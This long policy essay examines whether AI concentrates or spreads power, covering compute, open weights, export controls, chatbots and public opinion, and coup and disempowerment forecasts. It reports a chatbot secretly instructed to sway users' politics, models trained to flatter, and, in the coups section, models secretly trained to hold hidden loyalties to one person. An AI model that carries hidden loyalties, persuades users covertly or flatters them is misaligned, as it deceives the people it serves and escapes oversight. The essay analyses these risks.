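A standard Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model would take 19 of them, at tens of thousands of dollars each. Handling users' requests would take additional memory. A university could afford this, but very few households could.

Most people who use Kimi will therefore rely on a hosting company, but they have more choice than users of a closed model because any company with enough chips can host the same weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's own price in October was half that of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading Anthropic model.

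Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed frontier models by a year or less. Hosted models are also getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that cost $13 in December 2025 costs about $1 in December 2026.

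### What a provider can see and refuse

Encryption protects a request on its way to a hosted model, but the provider's computers normally have to decrypt it before running the model. The provider can then store the request, link it to an account and a payment card, and screen it with other software. It can also refuse to answer, close the account, replace the model or give its records to a court. Telegraph companies could also read and refuse messages, but few people sent them months of questions about their health, work and politics. Some AI providers promise not to keep requests, but customers generally can't verify that.

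A person who runs a model on their own machine doesn't have to send anything to its developer, and the developer cannot refuse their requests. Users can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, and some models need little retraining. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Local use therefore protects dissidents and criminals equally well. Someone who runs the same model on rented chips has to trust the company that owns the chips.

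### Washington and Beijing

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Some restricted chips still reach China. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

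On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simplified licensing for open-source exports.

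These two governments are, in a sense, competing jurisdictions. Washington could not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi, and Beijing cannot make Anthropic's models refuse a question about Tiananmen Square. But Luther's Germany had far more authorities, and a printer could set up shop in the next town for much less than a data center costs. If China's final rules let officials block new open-weight releases, the best new model that people elsewhere could download might be American. On Raschka's figures, that would increase the lag from about three months to six. Copies of Kimi already abroad would remain, as copies of PGP did.

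The rivalry offers less protection in hardware, because both countries depend on foreign equipment and factories. Stewart summarizes Epoch research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions.

### Who writes the rules

Companies decide who may use their hosted models and for what, so whoever controls a company also controls those rules. Anthropic's filing to go public, in October 2026, describes a structure that denies most shareholders this control. *Fortune* reported that month that a single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together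 can overrule the trust. The trust would take over once enough founders had left.

Legislators have done less. In October, when Congress already had a bill on frontier AI before it, Politico published another that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates thought Anthropic's version was weaker. It would have let the government block a model only if the government showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to revise that wording. In September, a British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Business Quarter*.

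The debate over these bills has mainly been about safety. Equal access to compute or models has received less attention, though an equal-access rule kept Britain's telegraph open to rival news agencies.

### A verdict for each layer

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, also divides the industry into layers. It finds that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist in every other layer. It covers nearly thirty systems, institutions and standards, and draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study such alternatives. Three organizations, including the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a blockchain network, wrote the case studies of their own projects. The center's summary names no sponsor. Interviews and self-written case studies are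 good for finding out which alternatives exist, but people who build alternatives are likely to be optimistic about them, and a working system may have few users.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* is more doubtful that a variety of AI users can make up for having only a few producers. It argues that a few companies control the most powerful models no matter how AI is deployed. Many strong institutions that use AI could still limit those companies' power, because the companies would have to satisfy all of them.

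The table scores each layer on the conditions from the historical cases. As before, the entries are judgments.

| Layer | Entry cost | Bottleneck | Competing jurisdictions | Ease of watching users | Who writes the rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Tens of billions of dollars | TSMC, ASML, three memory makers, five large owners | Few, all dependent on the same suppliers | Moderate | Governments, through export controls | Centralized |
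| Training frontier models | Tens of billions a year to lead, far less to follow | Compute | Two that matter most | Does not apply | Mostly the developers | Centralized among a few rivals |
| Running models | Several hundred thousand dollars for the best open model, little for small ones | Chips and, for closed models, the developer's permission | Several | High if hosted, low if local | Hosts, or the user if local | Partly decentralized |
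| Use | Very low | The provider, for anyone who needs the newest model | Several for services, few for users | High for most people | Mostly the providers | Widespread, but mostly by permission |

The conclusion that control is centralized is firmest for chips, because money alone cannot quickly produce another TSMC or ASML. Training is more competitive, and a company behind the leaders can come close to the best publicly available models on a much smaller budget. But only a few companies can decide what the most capable models will do, and they can keep those models to themselves.

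Whether AI use is decentralized depends on whether one counts access or control. More than a billion people can now get help from AI that once required a programmer, translator or lawyer, but most of them can do so only as long as a provider allows it. People who run open-weight models themselves do not need that permission, but they depend on a few developers, most of them Chinese, for better models.

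## Forecasts that AI will centralize decisions and opinion

A few companies can decide what the most capable AI models will do, but how those models affect everyone else is a separate question. Some economists expect AI to move decisions from local managers to headquarters. Some media commentators expect chatbots to move public opinion back toward expert views, after two decades in which social media moved it away. These forecasts concern different kinds of power, so one could be right and the other wrong.

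### Hayek's case for the person on the spot

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have that information. Often only somebody nearby knows that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty, or that a warehouse has spare stock. Such knowledge changes constantly, and people can't always put it into words. Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions. They don't need to understand the whole economy, because they can rely on prices. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* explains that a price compresses a great deal of detail into one usable number.

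Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralization. It makes local knowledge easier to transfer, because software can learn from sales records, sensors and transcripts of skilled people at work. It also helps central decision-makers process more of the information they receive. No executive could read daily reports from a thousand shops, but a model can take in hundreds of pages at once and search far more. Walmart's headquarters, for example, may now know better than Hayek's shopkeeper which customers like peppermint ice cream.

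### When central ownership pays

They turn this into a model of a headquarters and its local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Each manager works with one asset, such as a café and its ovens. Contracts can't specify everything a good manager does, including learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. How much effort managers make therefore depends on what they can expect to gain from it, and they can bargain for more if they own the café. Two numbers describe the business:

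- *λ* (at least 1) is the coordination multiplier. If *λ* is 1.5, a little extra effort is worth 50 percent more when headquarters directs the cafés together.
- *α* (from 0 to 1) is local autonomy, the share of the value of that effort that a manager with one café could obtain without headquarters.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each of them what they add on average across every order in which they could join the business. With two managers, what a manager can produce with headquarters alone has a weight of 1/6, and what the manager can produce without anyone has a weight of 1/2. The remaining part is the same whoever owns the cafés. Central ownership therefore gives managers a stronger incentive if:

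*λ*/6 > 1/6 + *α*/2, which simplifies to *λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so passing this threshold is enough to make central ownership more productive (Proposition 1). If *α* is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6.

The result assumes that headquarters can acquire the manager's local knowledge. If only the manager can ever know the neighborhood's tastes, giving headquarters ownership of the ovens weakens the manager's incentive and gains nothing, so the manager should own them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive this conclusion, which is also Hayek's, as Proposition 2.

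Proposition 3 adds a limit on what headquarters can process. Suppose that there are *N* similar managers, and that headquarters can handle the information from only *K* of their cafés. Central ownership is then more productive if:

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and *α* at 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can handle five cafés, the threshold is twice that value, about 2.49. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, the threshold falls to that value, and coordination would need to make effort only 24 percent more valuable, instead of 149 percent.

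These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A chain with a *λ* of 1.5 that can process five cafés fails the test, but central ownership could still be better, such as when headquarters' own work matters much more than the managers'. Because the formula doesn't cover firms below the threshold, it can't identify the point at which AI makes central ownership the better choice.

AI could also raise *α*, since a manager with a good model may need headquarters less. If *α* rose from 0.2 to 0.8 while headquarters could handle all ten cafés, the threshold would rise from 1.24 back to about 1.98. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to the branches, but they expect coordination to matter more where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Not every business has such interdependent decisions. A supermarket chain gains a lot from joint purchasing,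 while a group of family doctors may gain little.

### From cookie shops to Walmart

The early evidence for these forecasts comes mainly from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies began using a system to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to promote and when to give away samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The share of American retail spending going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Across industries, firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger.

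This fits the forecast but hardly tests it. Nearly all the evidence predates today's AI, and chains also grew because they could buy in bulk. A larger company also isn't necessarily more centralized. Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers had more autonomy where firms used a shared planning system, and less where private lines connected them to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves call for research on whether firms that adopt AI then centralize decisions.

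Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss what could keep decisions local. They think people may still do better than AI in rare situations that left few records to learn from, but expect that advantage to shrink. A trading program or a Mars rover can't wait for instructions from far away. The law may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may want a human judge. Rules on mergers and on moving data between services could also protect smaller firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such cases will cover a shrinking share of the economy, but concede that local decisions may work better during a turbulent transition.

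The telegraph is the closest historical parallel. It moved some diplomatic decisions from embassies to foreign ministries, but ministers had no extra time to read the additional telegrams. AI can do some of the reading, so it might centralize decisions further than the telegraph did. It might also carry out the orders. Lord Lytton defied the cabinet from India despite having a telegraph link to London. If software carried out orders as instructed, officials would have fewer chances to do the same.

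### The step from economic to political power

A store manager who no longer decides when to bake loses no political power, so the forecast that AI will centralize political power needs a further argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that larger companies can lobby more effectively, and that companies whose AI handles search and summaries become gatekeepers of public debate. They also raise, as an open question, whether people might invest less in education in the longer run if AI reduces its rewards, which could weaken civic life.

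Western Union fits the first two suggestions, since it lobbied successfully against a government telegraph and helped existing newspapers keep out rivals. But concentration doesn't always have that effect. Britain's telegraph monopoly treated competing news agencies equally, and American radio helped voters obtain relief money even while two networks dominated the evening audience. Political control doesn't require economic concentration, as China's censorship of hundreds of competing sites shows.

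Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their lobbying argument with research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that American policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organized interests more closely than those of average citizens. This is evidence that influence is unequal, but not that it became more unequal as industries concentrated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are more convincing when they write that the political consequences depend on how accountable the powerful are, which their economic model cannot predict.

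### The argument that chatbots bring opinion together

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Matthews distinguishes between media that make people's views of reality diverge and media that make them converge. His main example of convergence is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinnertime were showing one of three national newscasts, which relied on much the same official sources. Matthews puts chatbots in the same group because, without special instructions or context, they give everyone roughly the same answers.

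The philosopher Dan Williams made this case most fully in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) reports that Williams argues social media moved influence from experts and gatekeepers to the public, and that chatbots are "a technocratising force" that moves it back. They may do this better than experts can, since people often find experts condescending and chatbots don't threaten anyone's status. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that Williams sees chatbots as a commercial version of the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts for citizens and officials. According to another Hvylya article, Williams calls the thesis highly speculative.

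Jerusalem Demsas's *Are you there Grok?*, published in The Argument in May 2026, gives more attention to who makes the models. Only a handful of companies can build frontier models. These companies hire researchers from one another and train their models on overlapping collections of text, in which newspapers and academic publishers are heavily overrepresented. They then coach the models to stay close to mainstream expert opinion. People also increasingly read the AI's answer instead of its sources. Demsas cites a study from early 2026 in which 72 percent of Google searches with an AI summary ended without a click, compared with 54 percent of those without one.

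One objection is that people can ask the same model to argue for opposite conclusions. Demsas answers that varied outputs can still come from a few producers, just as the early press printed a wide range of views under a few gatekeepers. Demsas is right about who holds power over the models, but that doesn't establish that users will come to agree. Facebook had one owner, and its users still saw very different feeds. A forecast about opinion needs evidence about what people hear from chatbots and how they respond to it.

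### Burn-Murdoch's survey test

The *Financial Times* columnist Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tried to supply some in March 2026. He used tens of thousands of survey answers on policy and society, which came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American academic survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). James Rosen-Birch describes the method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had AI models play the part of users, gave half of them beliefs based on the survey, and let them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated:

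*New position* = 0.8 × *user's position* + 0.2 × *chatbot's position*

On average, Elon Musk's Grok pushed conversations toward the center-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and China's DeepSeek pushed them toward the center-left by similar amounts. All of them moved hardliners on both sides toward the middle, even when they had information about the user's politics. Their answers almost never supported conspiracy theories about vaccines or rigged elections.

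The formula itself produces much of the convergence. Suppose one user is at 10 on a 100-point scale, another is at 90, and the chatbot tells both 60. Their new positions are 20 and 84, so the gap shrinks from 80 points to 64. The gap would shrink by a fifth whatever the chatbot said, as long as it gave both users the same answer. The test therefore shows where chatbots stand and how much they adapt to users, but not how far real people move.

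Rosen-Birch makes a related criticism. The study that Burn-Murdoch used to justify the 20 percent weight tested chatbots that were instructed to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots are not. It also tested them on humans, and nobody has shown that one model changing another's answer resembles a person changing their mind. Rosen-Birch adds that chatbots flatter their users, which Burn-Murdoch checked for, but only with simulated users.

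*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, questions the scale. It reports that the survey items exaggerate the differences between the parties, so that the "far left" position is roughly Barack Obama's. It also objects to treating moderate views as neutral, since today's fringe opinion sometimes proves correct. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives that objection some support. Six chatbots backed a policy about 70 percent of the time when it already existed, but only about 34 percent when the same trade-off was presented as new. If chatbots do make opinions converge, they may move them toward existing policies.

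### What happens when real people talk to chatbots

Two large experiments in 2026 tested for convergence of opinion among human participants, with conflicting results. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading models about a set of policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. They compared the results with those of earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and debates in small groups.

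About 44 percent of those who discussed policy with the chatbot said that it had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the deliberative polls, was practically unchanged after the chats. The spread of individual opinions grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group.

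Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that consulting a chatbot made people's decisions more alike, even in an experiment designed to reveal the effects of flattery. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, from dividing money with a stranger to forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82.3 percent had expected the chatbot to drive them apart.

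Users apparently discounted the flattery and kept the information. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter more, the convergence weakened, but users still ended up no further apart than people without a chatbot. Participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This goes against the common worry that commercial incentives favor flattery, though *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which users trusted flattering chatbots and preferred them to others.

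It isn't clear why the two experiments differ. Political opinions may be more tied to party loyalty than decisions about money are, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between decisions with a correct answer and those that depended on taste. *DeliberationBench* is the more relevant test of the claim that chatbots will depolarize politics, and it gives that claim little support.

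Both experiments also study people who talk to a chatbot alone, but many people use chatbots to write to others. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that AI-assisted replies strengthen shared views among like-minded users and soften disagreement across party lines. It predicts that the first effect will outweigh the second, since people on social media mostly talk to their own side. In a simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that a model instructed to be neutral moved like-minded groups toward more balanced views, but that giving the model a user's profile affected opinions much more. Companies are making chatbots remember more about each user, so Matthews's point that chatbots treat everyone alike may become less true.

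### Owners who tune the model

The models are fairly alike, which supports Demsas. Hewitt and colleagues tested six and found no reliable differences in how they changed people's views. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 issues in Sweden's election. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics and favored no single party. Grok was the exception, deviating on migration, crime and gender.

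Musk has said that he wants Grok to be closer to his own views, but retuning it has proved difficult. In 2025, after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler within days, and the company reversed many of the changes. The Argument notes that a later version still scored as left-leaning in one analysis, and suggests that training text limits how far an owner can shift a model's views. The Swedish results suggest that the limit isn't very tight. A 2025 White House order against "woke" AI in federal agencies also gives companies that sell to the government a reason to adjust their models.

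The best evidence on how much a chatbot's owner could shift users' opinions is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For some of them, it had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' opinions had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. Other participants' opinions moved 0.36 standard deviations after a single conversation at the end in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them. On a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

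The hidden campaign failed to reach many people and had little effect on those it reached. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its targets never encountered its arguments, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics. Among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained discussion. Repetition didn't help much either, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, though they kept using it about as much.

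These results suggest that quiet mass persuasion is harder than laboratory studies had implied, but still possible. A one-point effect could decide a close election, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect on votes or an effect of more than three points. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations shifted opinions even when the model was not instructed to argue for a side. According to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), if millions of people use one model to edit what they write, its small biases could also spread through their networks.

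The experiment also tested only arguments a chatbot added, not information it withheld. In the early 2010s, Chinese censors concentrated on deleting posts that might bring people together to act. An owner or government with similar aims could have a chatbot decline to say where a protest is, and a user who never learned of the protest would have no reason to be suspicious.

### Three networks, or one ministry

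The history of broadcasting supports the view that a few broadcasters can give a country a common picture of events, but it gives much less support to the idea that the picture will be moderate. Burn-Murdoch describes radio and television as a monopoly of elites and experts, which fits the BBC and the American networks. But German radio favored the democratic government until January 1933 and the Nazis a few weeks later, and the Rwandan radio station RTLM called for genocide. American television news stayed close to official opinion because three companies competed for the same broad audience and depended on the same sources.

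Chatbot companies also want a broad audience, and a firm that sells to lawyers and engineers has good reason to make its models accurate. However, anyone in the 1960s could see what the networks were broadcasting, while a chatbot's answers are private and can differ between users. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could regularly ask each chatbot the same questions and watch for political changes in the answers. Such audits would catch a general shift, but probably not answers tailored to particular people.

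A government that wanted to redirect chatbots as the Nazis redirected German radio would have to control every widely used model and block the rest. It would also have to deal with copies of open-weight models on its citizens' own computers, because it can't change those copies remotely.

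## Forecasts about rulers, companies and citizens

Most forecasts that AI will concentrate political power depend on the possibility that governments will no longer need citizens to pay taxes, process paperwork or serve in the police. A government in that position may gain power over its citizens even if it cannot control what chatbots tell them. Forecasts that AI will disperse power are based on how quickly it spreads to people and companies that governments already struggle to supervise.

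### Coups without soldiers

In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union. They controlled state television and sent tanks into Moscow, but officers in the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do these people's jobs, a head of state could replace them with systems that answer to one person. Someone at an AI company could also secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the loyalty might stay hidden after the army or civil service adopted the model. Or a company's leaders could keep the best model for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone who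 might stop them.

Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone complies is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. Real soldiers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but replacing most of them with AI still leaves fewer people who could stop the plot by refusing.

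The forecast also depends on weapons that work without human crews, and on a group having a large enough lead that no rival can resist it. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, letting outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several bodies access to the most capable systems.

A recent American dispute suggests how such limits might work. According to the Hoover Institution, the US Department of War wanted to deploy Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful use", and the dispute raised the question of whether a company can insist on contractual limits, including on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier's refusal could partly restrain a government, as a reluctant officer's can. But that restraint lasts only while the government needs the supplier, and an elected government can reasonably object to a private company deciding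 how it defends the country.

### States that do not need their taxpayers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how citizens could lose power without a coup. They expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff, then replace managers, and eventually run with very few employees. Governments would collect less income tax and rely mainly on taxes from AI companies and other large firms. Governments would then earn little by educating their citizens, and citizens could no longer pressure them by withholding work.

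The closest precedent is the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. But resource-rich countries differ a great deal. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

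Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by what rulers feared. Oman's sultan faced a rebellion in the 1970s, which gave him reason to win support with public services. Their explanation makes the forecast more worrying in one respect, because AI surveillance could remove that reason by making rebellion hopeless. Norway is a more encouraging case, since it gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the state.

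Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from taxes to the rest of society. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and markets cannot function without them. American workers, for example, have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI takes over the work, people will have less income to spend unless governments redistribute it, and police officers and judges who might have used their discretion will have less influence.

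In this account, nobody has to plan the result. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits lobbying for more automation. People might become richer while losing their say over what the economy produces, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy. Unlike Davidson and colleagues, Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the power could pass to AI systems rather than to a small group of people.

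AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the public will not be able to hold the AI industry accountable unless governments confront the power that large technology firms already have. This forecast is easier to assess now because a few firms already own most AI compute, but owning compute doesn't by itself give a firm control over a government.

The longer forecasts depend on less well-supported steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. This is questionable because workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and they could elect a government that taxes or restricts automation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish handing over decisions from losing power permanently. A ministry that lets software decide benefit claims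 may still be able to overrule it, replace it or go back to human staff. Each step toward permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence, and so far the evidence is much better for delegation than for the later steps.

### Governments that fall behind

Samuel Hammond makes the opposite forecast in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He expects widespread access to powerful AI to be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press" and draws a parallel with the English Civil War. Parliament's control over printing nearly collapsed in 1643, and religious radicals could then more easily find one another and organize against the established Church.

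In a later essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond describes how the American government might lose control if it fails to adapt. In his scenario, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and new drugs pile up awaiting the regulator's approval. People turn to private arbitrators, schools and security services. Hammond compares this to the effect of Uber and Lyft on New York City, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years.

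In the taxi example, however, a public commission lost authority mainly to a few companies, and drivers gained little of it. Printing also strengthened governments in the long run. Hammond acknowledged this in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, crediting printing with helping early modern states form bureaucracies, which fits what happened in the German territories after Luther. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI could push a free society toward either a despotic state or one too weak to govern.

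Hammond also gave dates, which makes his forecast easier to check than most. He expected a worldwide rush to nationalize computing infrastructure between 2024 and 2027, but private companies still own most AI compute. He expected open models to have fallen further behind proprietary ones in 2028 to 2031, though for now the best open models are only a few months behind.

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open-weight AI models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Hammond agrees that such models are "an essential check" on monopoly by governments or technology firms. But he warns that if attackers gain from them faster than defenders can adapt, frightened citizens may accept far more surveillance, as Americans did after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

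A downloaded open model is as capable as the copy in a data center, but the amount of work it can do depends on how many copies its owner can run. A dissident group with one rented server might run a few copies, while a ministry with a data center could run many thousands. Open weights therefore protect access to information and advice better than they equalize labor or force.

### Slow diffusion

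Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will have time to respond to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that people and organizations will keep control of it, and that supervising it will become a growing part of many jobs. According to a review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow because inventing a better model, turning it into a useful product and persuading whole professions to adopt it are separate steps. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says he expects the transformation to take decades and advises policymakers to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

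Narayanan and Kapoor mainly claim that existing checks on power will survive, rather than that power will become more dispersed. They count concentrated power among the risks of a normal technology. Access to AI has already spread quickly, but an agency that gives its staff a chatbot has not necessarily reorganized its work around it. The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that the speed of adoption is weaker evidence than they think. A technology's effects may arrive gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike those of earlier technologies.

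### How worried the experts are

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

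Power centralization ranked fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, only 0.02 points below the three risks tied for first. The experts estimated an 18 percent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, and an 11 percent chance if they took cost-effective ones. When all the participants chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralization, making it second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

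The 18 percent figure covers more than the risk of an AI dictatorship. The definition of power centralization included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 12 to 25 percent. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The list covered only risks and had no entry for AI spreading power more widely, so the results can't be used to compare forecasts of centralization and decentralization.

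### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Governments used AI for political control well before today's models. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared reports of unrest across China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems in the 2010s. Police agencies bought more after unrest in their area.

To test whether buying facial recognition reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues used differences in the weather, since people are more likely to protest on pleasant days. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including products for commercial customers. Political control and innovation therefore supported each other, contrary to the common view that repression holds back a country's technology.

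In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions despite the surveillance systems. Some participants said police later traced them through their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Facial recognition helped officers find people, but officers still had to make the arrests. The Chinese evidence therefore supports forecasts about surveillance better than forecasts that governments will no longer need police.

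### Messages and work

The presses, telegraphs, radios and cassettes in the earlier cases copied or carried messages, but people still had to act on them. Khomeini could call for a strike on tape, but workers had to stop work, and the Shah's soldiers had to decide whether to shoot. AI can spread a message and do some of the work needed to carry it out. This difference weakens the historical analogy most for forecasts about labor and force.

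Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and argue that some AI systems already exercise power themselves, while earlier technologies mainly amplified the power of others. A system that approves loans makes decisions that matter, but the bank chose to install it and can remove it, so for now the power is better described as the bank's. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganize information and coordinate large numbers of people. The comparison is useful, but a bureaucracy, unlike a model, consists of people who can leak documents, resign or delay work.

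Skeptics can fairly reply that people have called every major technology exceptional. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) reviews changes from the invention of writing to the internet and finds that societies eventually brought all of them under new rules and institutions. Computing has also repeatedly spread to more users while production stayed concentrated, and AI is now in roughly the same position. This history is a good reason to doubt any claim that old patterns no longer apply. But the adjustment can take a long time, as it did after Luther, when religious conflict lasted more than a century.

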